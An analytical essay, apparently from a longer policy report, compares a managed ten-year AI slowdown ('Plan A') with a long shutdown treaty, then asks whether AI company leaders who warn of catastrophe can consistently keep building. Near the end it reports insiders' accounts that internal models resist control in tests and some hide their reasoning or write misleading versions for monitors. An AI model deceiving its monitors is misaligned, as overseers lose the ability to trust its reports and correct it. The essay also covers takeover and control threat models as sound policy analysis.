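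*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that a well-executed ten-year Plan A would have a 95 per cent chance of leading to a great future. A crude ten-year slowdown, enforced by harsh limits on computing power with no exception for safety research, would have a 50 per cent chance, and no slowdown would have a 20 per cent chance. On these estimates, a crude slowdown adds 30 percentage points, and managing it well adds another 45. Kokotajlo is less optimistic. According to Rodriguez and Cox, he expects a roughly 15 per cent chance of catastrophe even if Plan A happens. His figure and the 95 per cent estimate both assume that governments carry out a very intricate plan, and the case for a simpler rule is that they probably won't manage it.

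A shutdown is simpler than Plan A but asks people to give up more, and those who debated the two plans did not agree that this would lose it political support. A defender of the shutdown pointed out that the hardest step, getting rival governments to find their chips and let each other inspect them, is the same in both. Once countries had done that for Plan A, a shutdown would take only two or three more steps, and the defender thought it would be odd if those were the impossible ones. A supporter of Plan A partly agreed, since a shutdown might appeal to people who dislike technology in general, whereas Plan A would let AI take over a large part of the economy.

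A shutdown also has a natural stopping place: two countries that want to halt can agree on today's models as the limit without working out what each new level of ability would mean for them. Past that point, every further step is open to bargaining, and each country may suspect the other of proposing limits that favor its own companies.

### What if Plan A breaks down?

Under Plan A, governments hold back improvements in algorithms, which spread easily and are hard to take back, and let AI improve mainly through more computing power, which inspectors can see and guard. Developers can also use the extra computing power to run safer but less efficient models. For example, they could keep to large models that reason in readable words, although a smaller model that reasoned in an unreadable form might be just as capable.

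Tom Davidson's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, published by Forethought, argues that this creates a new danger, because computing power keeps growing and AI would improve itself much faster if the deal later failed. In the scenario, the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase makes the period of rapid self-improvement about five times faster. That period would therefore go about 25 times faster (5 × 5) if the deal failed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it failed in 2040. A process that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

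Companies would also have to publish their algorithmic discoveries, including those the governments judged too dangerous to use. This adds to the danger, because a country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. As more countries and companies acquired enough chips, more of them could do this, and each would have a reason to move first for fear that another was about to.

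Plan A would make the chips easy to destroy. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would need regular permission from the other side to keep running. If the deal failed, both countries would return to smaller stocks of chips that they had set aside at the start. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* puts the data centres in these locations because neither country could defend them there, so each would have good reason to wreck its own before the other could seize them. If they were further from the rival country, the two countries might go to war over them, or might not bother to destroy them.

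Davidson doubts that governments would carry out the threat. Each country would have to notice cheating and respond almost at once, because a delay of even a few days could give the other side time to build a superintelligence. It would have to destroy the other side's robot-run factories as well as its data centres, because the factories could quickly replace the data centres. By then, those factories might make up most of the economy.

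China would have a further reason to hesitate. In the scenario, by 2040 it has 20 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States has 35 per cent. The stocks set aside at the start reflect the balance before the deal, when China had 8 per cent and the United States 80 per cent. If the United States cheated and China retaliated as planned, China would go from having over half as much computing power as the United States to having a tenth as much. Retaliating would hurt China more than the United States, so the threat is not very convincing.

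How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. Davidson points out that if a race to superintelligence is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, a faster race can hardly be worse. But if the risk is 10 per cent, partly because a shortage of chips would have kept progress gradual, a world full of chips could be far more dangerous than the one Plan A was meant to fix.

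The figures below are invented. They show how a plan's length, the stability of its deal and the danger of a breakdown combine. Plan A takes ten years and then carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with thirty years and a 2 per cent risk for a shutdown. If either deal fails early, the race resumes with a 50 per cent risk, except in the last row.

| Assumption | Catastrophe under Plan A | Catastrophe under a thirty-year shutdown |
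|---|---|---|
| Both deals have a 9% chance of failing each year | 34% | 47% |
| Both deals have a 2% chance of failing each year | 17% | 24% |
| Plan A's deal has a 9% chance of failing each year, the shutdown's 2% | 34% | 24% |
| Both have a 9% chance, but the race after Plan A carries an 80% risk | 53% | 47% |

When the two deals are equally fragile, Plan A does better because it finishes sooner. The shutdown does better if its deal is much less likely to break down, or if Plan A makes a breakdown much more dangerous. The table leaves out what people learn before a deal fails, which Lifland says favours Plan A. It also leaves out the possibility of ending the shutdown early.

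Davidson's objection still partly applies to MIRI's treaty, because the treaty lets factories keep making chips as long as inspectors can track them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that broke the treaty might therefore build superintelligence quickly, leaving others little time to intervene. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories, a country that broke away might need ten years or more to rebuild them. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing AI. Some readers of Plan A have proposed dismantling the factories as part of Plan S, and one supporter of Plan A conceded that this might be at least as good as Plan A.

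Davidson's alternative is to freeze the number of chips and let AI improve slowly through better algorithms. He isn't sure this is safer, since it gives up extra computing power that could be used for safety. But he thinks people should start there because governments could allow more chips later, while they would be very reluctant to destroy data centres they had spent years building. He still sympathises with Plan A overall and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover.

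### Secret projects and better algorithms

Both plans could also fail while everyone appears to comply. If inspectors find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, the remaining 1.5 per cent could be in a secret laboratory. The project's median estimate is that a competent Chinese effort could secretly divert about 0.5 per cent of the world's computing power, and *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that an American one could divert about the same. It puts the chance of such an effort overtaking the official projects, or coming close enough to force them to hurry, at around 20 per cent.

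Under Plan A, the official projects keep advancing while a secret one tries to catch up. If the world's stock of chips grows a hundredfold and the secret stock stays the same size, the secret share falls from 1.5 per cent to 0.015 per cent. Alexander reports that a secret project would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage, by which time Plan A should be nearly finished.

Official projects make no progress during a shutdown, so even a slow secret project eventually passes them. Suppose that the critical threshold is two years of ordinary progress away, and that a secret laboratory works at a twentieth of the ordinary pace. It would reach the threshold in forty years, too late to affect a ten-year plan but soon enough to defeat a fifty-year one. One supporter of Plan A imagined the year 2040 in a world that had stopped making advanced chips. Countries still cannot agree on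 how to resume AI development, while a secret project with 100,000 old chips is a few years from automating its own research. Scher and colleagues admit that leaders might one day have to weigh the danger of such a project against the danger of ending the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

Some leaders might also want a secret project for personal reasons. In the debate over the two plans, one participant favoured a shutdown but expected governments to defy it. The participant argued that most powerful people are over fifty and might privately accept odds they would never defend in public, because a superintelligence might cure ageing before they die. Others replied that even a 5 per cent chance of destroying the world horrifies most people, but a secret project needs only a few people who don't feel that way.

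A shutdown has one advantage against cheats. Under Plan A, a secret project can read everybody else's research. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* estimates that if all research were public, about 38 per cent of AI progress would leak to such projects in a usable form. It puts the figure at 7 per cent if auditors worked in isolation and revealed almost nothing, but outsiders would then learn nothing useful about the models' safety. MIRI's treaty would stop much of the research that could leak, if its research ban works.

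That condition would be hard to meet, because inspectors can count chips but can't see what someone is thinking or writing on a whiteboard. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips a dangerous project needs each year, and if the threefold yearly trend continued, ordinary computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor ordinary computers and think it would be wrong to try. Alexander cites the same trend as a reason not to wait too long, because stopping it completely might require measures that look authoritarian. A long shutdown therefore depends on nearly stopping algorithmic progress, while Plan A only needs to slow it for about ten years.

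### Could a shutdown last for ever?

Matthew Barnett warned in 2023 that people who ask for a pause might get a permanent ban. A reply to Lifland cited the halt on human cloning, and to some extent the decline of nuclear power, as evidence that countries can stop a technology. But the cloning example also supports Barnett's concern, because that halt has no set end date.

This could happen with AI. The treaty's conditions for resuming include an established consensus among experts, which a determined minority could block for a long time. Officials would also have a reason to delay approval, because they would be blamed for a disaster that followed it but hardly ever for a cure that researchers never found. If the United States and China both had to agree, either could keep the ban in place for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fear of losing its position.

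A permanent ban would fail by MIRI's own standards, since its leaders want humanity to build smarter-than-human AI eventually. It would also make the monitoring permanent. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could misuse a system that tracks chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because if a company succeeds in aligning a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people will control it. That argument is reasonable if the monitoring lasts twenty years, but weaker if it never ends.

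Barnett's worry is hard to combine with Lifland's. A deal with less than a 10 per cent chance of lasting thirty years is very unlikely to become a permanent ban. A critic of shutdowns can fairly say that nobody knows whether the deal would collapse or become permanent, but cannot treat both as highly likely. The two dangers also require opposite precautions. People who mainly fear collapse should make the deal hard to leave, while those who mainly fear a permanent ban should set a fixed date for renewal.

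### Where both plans lead

If researchers show that superintelligence can be built safely, both plans end with people building it, and neither depends on a particular date. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario reaches superintelligence in 2040 mainly for the story, and that if trustworthy AIs judged that they needed until 2100 to be certain, people should give them that long.

The plans also become more alike if safety turns out to be unachievable. One supporter of Plan A said that if its methods of control failed, people should fall back on enhancing human intelligence, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares recommend. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that moving to better AIs might be worthwhile even for someone who thinks alignment can never succeed, because it would produce clearer evidence of misalignment and so make it easier to agree on a more stable halt.

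The remaining dispute is over how capable AI should become during the search for that evidence. Supporters of Plan A want AIs as capable as the best human experts to do most of the searching, while supporters of a shutdown want humans to do it with existing AI. The answer depends mainly on whether people can control expert-level AI well enough to trust its work, and nobody has yet built such a system and tested it under the conditions Plan A describes.

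Governments have adopted neither plan. Scher and colleagues write that the political will for their treaty does not exist, and Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's team gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Both plans begin with much the same steps: locating the chips, training inspectors and persuading the United States and China that each can check on the other. Governments could take all of these steps and would not have to choose between the plans until a company asked to train the next model.

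## Can someone believe the risk claim and still ask only for a slowdown?

Many people find it absurd that the leaders of the companies that would ask to train the next model also warn that such models may escape human control. The economist Baker (2026) wrote in *The Big Whine* that if these leaders really fear a catastrophe, the obvious solution is to "shut the company down". He compared them to a fertiliser company that discovers its product could give millions of people cancer, issues a warning and keeps making it by the truckload. In *Counterfeit righteousness*, Kampmark (2026) asked, "So why did they develop it?"

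A more formal version, *The MisAnthropic Statement*, appeared on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement, which says that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control, "yet races to build it first", and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organisers also accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as a core advantage, dropping its commitment to pause, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week.

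Soares, Yampolskiy and Ralston all signed the statement, which does not ask for a shutdown. Guillaume Verdon also signed it, though he founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and presumably does not want Anthropic to stop. People can agree that a company's words and actions conflict but disagree about which should change.

Critics mix three accusations. They may mean that the beliefs contradict each other, that the speakers do not believe their own warnings, or that the speakers do believe them and are acting wrongly. Baker suspects insincerity, while the Center for AI Safety mainly accuses Anthropic of acting wrongly. A good answer to one accusation may not answer the others, because a liar can be consistent and a sincere person can still do wrong.

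### Do the beliefs contradict each other?

Someone who is certain that no method of control could ever work, and who accepts the other premises of the shutdown argument, cannot consistently want companies to keep moving slowly towards superintelligence. But hardly anyone at the companies claims to be that certain. *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down* (Shultz, 2026) quotes a September post in which Anthropic's alignment lead put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. Someone who believes this can also believe that disaster probably won't happen and that careful work makes it less likely. Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because he thinks the risk depends on how people build it.

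That answers the charge of contradiction but not the charge of wrongdoing. An engineer who thinks a new bridge has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing can open it to traffic without contradicting herself, but she needs an extraordinarily good reason. Amodei's reason is that the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it.

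Someone can also consistently want a shutdown and ask for less. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith explained why he was taking a job at a company whose technology he thinks has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He believes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the world should prevent anyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely. He took the job anyway, to help design the character of Anthropic's models.

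A forum post, *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, gives a tactical reason for asking only for a slowdown. A phased slowdown that binds every company could work like an arms-control agreement, so that no company loses ground by slowing down alone. It would also avoid the commercial and political shock of a sudden stop.

People who use this defence should say what they would prefer, or officials will take the smaller request as an expert's opinion of what is enough. Carlsmith states his preference, but a commenter on his essay observed that many Anthropic employees seem to share his views and that the company's lobbying does not appear to reflect them. Amodei cannot use the defence, because he thinks a stop is undesirable as well as infeasible and considers a slowdown the best policy.

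### What would one company achieve by quitting?

Baker's fertiliser company can end the danger by closing if nobody else makes the same fertiliser. AI companies have rivals, and some of them have refused to slow down. Zuckerberg, for example, wrote that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely at its own pace, as Huamani reported.

Suppose a company puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent if everyone races, 19 per cent if it alone quits, and 5 per cent if everyone stops. Quitting alone would lower the risk by only one percentage point, while a joint stop would lower it by fifteen, so the company has a strong reason to call for a joint stop and promise to take part. It can do this without contradicting itself, even while it keeps racing.

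By its own estimate, the company raises the risk from 19 to 20 per cent by participating, so it cannot assume that it does good by staying. An added 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. To make up for that, the company has to achieve something by staying that it could not achieve by leaving, most plausibly a better chance of a joint stop.

| What the company does | Chance that everyone stops | Total risk |
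|---|---|---|
| Races and asks for nothing | 0% | 20% |
| Quits, and nobody follows | 0% | 19% |
| Races while calling for a joint stop | 5% | 19.25% |
| Races while calling for a joint stop, with more influence | 10% | 18.5% |
| Quits, and alarms the others | 10% | 17.6% |

If quitting would have no effect on the others, staying is better only if it creates more than about a 7 per cent chance of a joint stop. If quitting would create a 10 per cent chance of a joint stop, staying has to create more than a 16 per cent chance.

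Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, thinks the decision to pause alone often depends on this comparison. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's essay, he said, speaking only for himself, that he would want no part in building an AI that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If it was only possible that the AI could take over and would want to, he would ask what a pause could accomplish, since other companies and governments might start taking the danger seriously or might laugh at "those crazy safety doomers" and continue the race.

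He is right that this is a hard political judgement. It is also convenient for a company, because as long as the evidence is unclear, someone can always argue that stopping now would achieve nothing. Carlsmith allows that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own and publish its alignment research or turn to advocacy. Neither he nor Karnofsky names a level of capability at which that should happen.

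### Does a careful company make the race safer?

Amodei's claim is stronger than anything in the example. He thinks Anthropic can make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist, so the risk would rise above 20 per cent if it quit. He calls the mechanism a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Other developers can also adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes.

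This probably has some effect. It should work best for practices that help a company hire people and require little sacrifice, and less well for those that would make it lose the lead, which matter most for a slowdown. Amodei also admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and Anthropic has a strong incentive to guess in its own favour.

Anthropic's reason for staying at the very front is weaker still. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of conduct that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin thinks clashes with Anthropic's warnings. It includes a comment, made after the White House accord, that "you can't do safety from second place". But Amodei wrote in November that a race to the top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. If so, Anthropic could fall somewhat behind, speed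 up its rivals less, and keep part of its influence.

"Someone else would do it" is also an excuse that every competitor can use. Suppose five companies are racing, and each would lower the risk by only one point if it alone quit. Each can truthfully say that quitting alone would change little, yet together they are responsible for fifteen points of risk. The excuse works equally well for the most careful company and the most reckless one, so it cannot show that either should stay.

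People who reasoned this way have already added competitors to the race. Goertzel (2026) recalls in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Musk was alarmed by the arguments in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and then set out to build a superintelligent AI himself. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that seven OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they felt that OpenAI's leaders were not taking safety seriously enough. They may have been right, but OpenAI did not slow down, and it now has a competitor worth about a trillion dollars.

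A leading company's departure might also slow AI development more than the example assumes, because rivals learn from the best models and copy the methods behind them.

Amodei's other reason for staying is that authoritarian powers may get the technology first if companies like his do not build it. This is a serious objection to American companies stopping by themselves, but not to the joint stop in the example, because the risk falls to 5 per cent only if "everyone" includes Chinese developers.

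### Does a slowdown lead towards a shutdown?

Supporters of a slowdown can also argue that it gives governments the inspectors and enforcement powers that a shutdown would need. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a commentary on the petition that AI company employees signed in July, distinguishes slowing down now from preparing to be able to slow down. Until the attack on Hugging Face, he would have opposed forcing companies to slow down, partly because the tools for doing it were poor. The poor state of those tools is a reason to improve them, whichever policy one prefers.

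The new institutions might also be unable to stop anything. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, makes this objection to Amodei's embedded evaluators in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He asks who would pay them. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators paid a fifth as much as the staff they work beside will eventually apply to join them, and evaluators paid the same, with money from Anthropic's own backers, are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the one between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen. He argues that supervisors inside banks can do their job because the government requires the banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines.

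Amodei's November essay partly answers this objection by asking for laws instead of voluntary promises. A law that pays evaluators from public funds and has them report to someone who can halt a training run would be a real step towards the ability to stop, unlike a scheme that the companies fund and can cancel.

A modest request may also use up the political will for a larger one. Legislators who have passed a law requiring companies to wait 60 days before using a new model may feel that they have dealt with AI. But a failed demand for a shutdown, or one that looks foolish a year later, can make people less willing to listen the next time.

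We can compare the two campaigns using the same invented figures. Suppose a slowdown would reduce the risk from 20 to 12 per cent, and a campaign for one has a 40 per cent chance of success. The expected risk is then 16.8 per cent. A full stop would reduce the risk much further, but a campaign for one would need a better than 21 per cent chance of success to match that figure. If a slowdown had a one in four chance of leading to a full stop, the expected risk under the slowdown campaign would fall to 16.1 per cent, and the campaign for a full stop would need a 26 per cent chance of success to match it.

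A person who wants a shutdown can reasonably campaign for a slowdown if they think governments are very unlikely to agree to anything more. That judgement can quickly become outdated, and it depends partly on what influential people are willing to ask for. A shutdown will continue to seem unattainable if everyone who privately wants one asks only for a slowdown because they think they can't get more.

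### Do the companies believe their own warnings?

Baker suggests several selfish motives for the warnings. They advertise the product, because an AI that could destroy humanity must be impressive, and this may excite investors who have begun to doubt. They might also persuade the government to subsidise the companies or protect them from lawsuits. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen report his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying with the plan, while the makers of small custom models cannot.

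Alexander thinks all such explanations are clearly false. He points out that experts with no company to promote are just as worried. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, both began warning the public in 2023, and Hinton left Google to do so. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with them, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he is not worried. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, risked $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it.

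This is good evidence that the companies did not make up the danger, but it is little evidence of what their leaders believe. Amodei's record is better evidence on that point. In 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he was debating the risks of superintelligence with Yudkowsky. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety. It is therefore very unlikely that he invented the concern to sell shares in 2026.

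Someone can be sincere about the danger and still misjudge the remedy. Karpf believes that Amodei means what he says, but thinks the concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay selling shares. He adds that the proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. Goertzel describes real worry that is "thoroughly tangled up with crass self-interest".

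Amodei answered Calvin's list with his own, which includes support for a California safety law when regulation was unpopular, strict safeguards against the misuse of models for biological weapons, a delay to the Mythos model, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a good deal by making these decisions, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. They make it hard to believe that the company cares only about profit. But Calvin had also listed $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and came before his call for a slowdown. That explains the timing, but someone who fears that self-improvement will outrun human control would presumably want to reconsider such spending.

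Employees face a smaller version of the same conflict, because much of their pay comes in shares that would lose value if the company stopped. Carlsmith acknowledged this and decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly for what he could donate and partly for his own security and freedom. Another Anthropic employee wrote in the discussion that the value of the shares hardly influenced their decisions, and someone replied that people are not aware of everything that influences them. A person in this position can sincerely believe the whole warning and still find a good reason to continue each time the question comes up.

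Sacks may be right that the proposed rules would favour large companies, but a rule can help Anthropic and still reduce the risk. If small companies can build dangerous models too, exempting them would leave those models outside the rules. People can judge whether a rule makes sense without knowing why Amodei proposed it.

### What do people inside the companies conclude?

Some employees have reached the conclusion Baker thinks they should. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the newest internal models had become difficult, if not impossible, to control in tests, and that some hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want their companies to stop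 training new models entirely. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people who knew the models well feared that those executives would choose profit over safety.

Mills's sources are anonymous, and Anthropic alone has more than 5,000 employees, so the account does not show how many employees want to stop. In their replies, the companies did not deny the debate. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

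*Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic on 9 September. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Shultz was unimpressed, because Coxon had apparently spent only a few months at Anthropic and offered little hard evidence of what he had seen there. But Anthropic's alignment lead replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger and that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The alignment lead stayed, believing that Anthropic was trying its best, so two people who largely agreed about the risk acted in opposite ways.

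Even Coxon's side asked for less than a full halt. Nolan reports that Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would let human researchers keep building more capable AI themselves.
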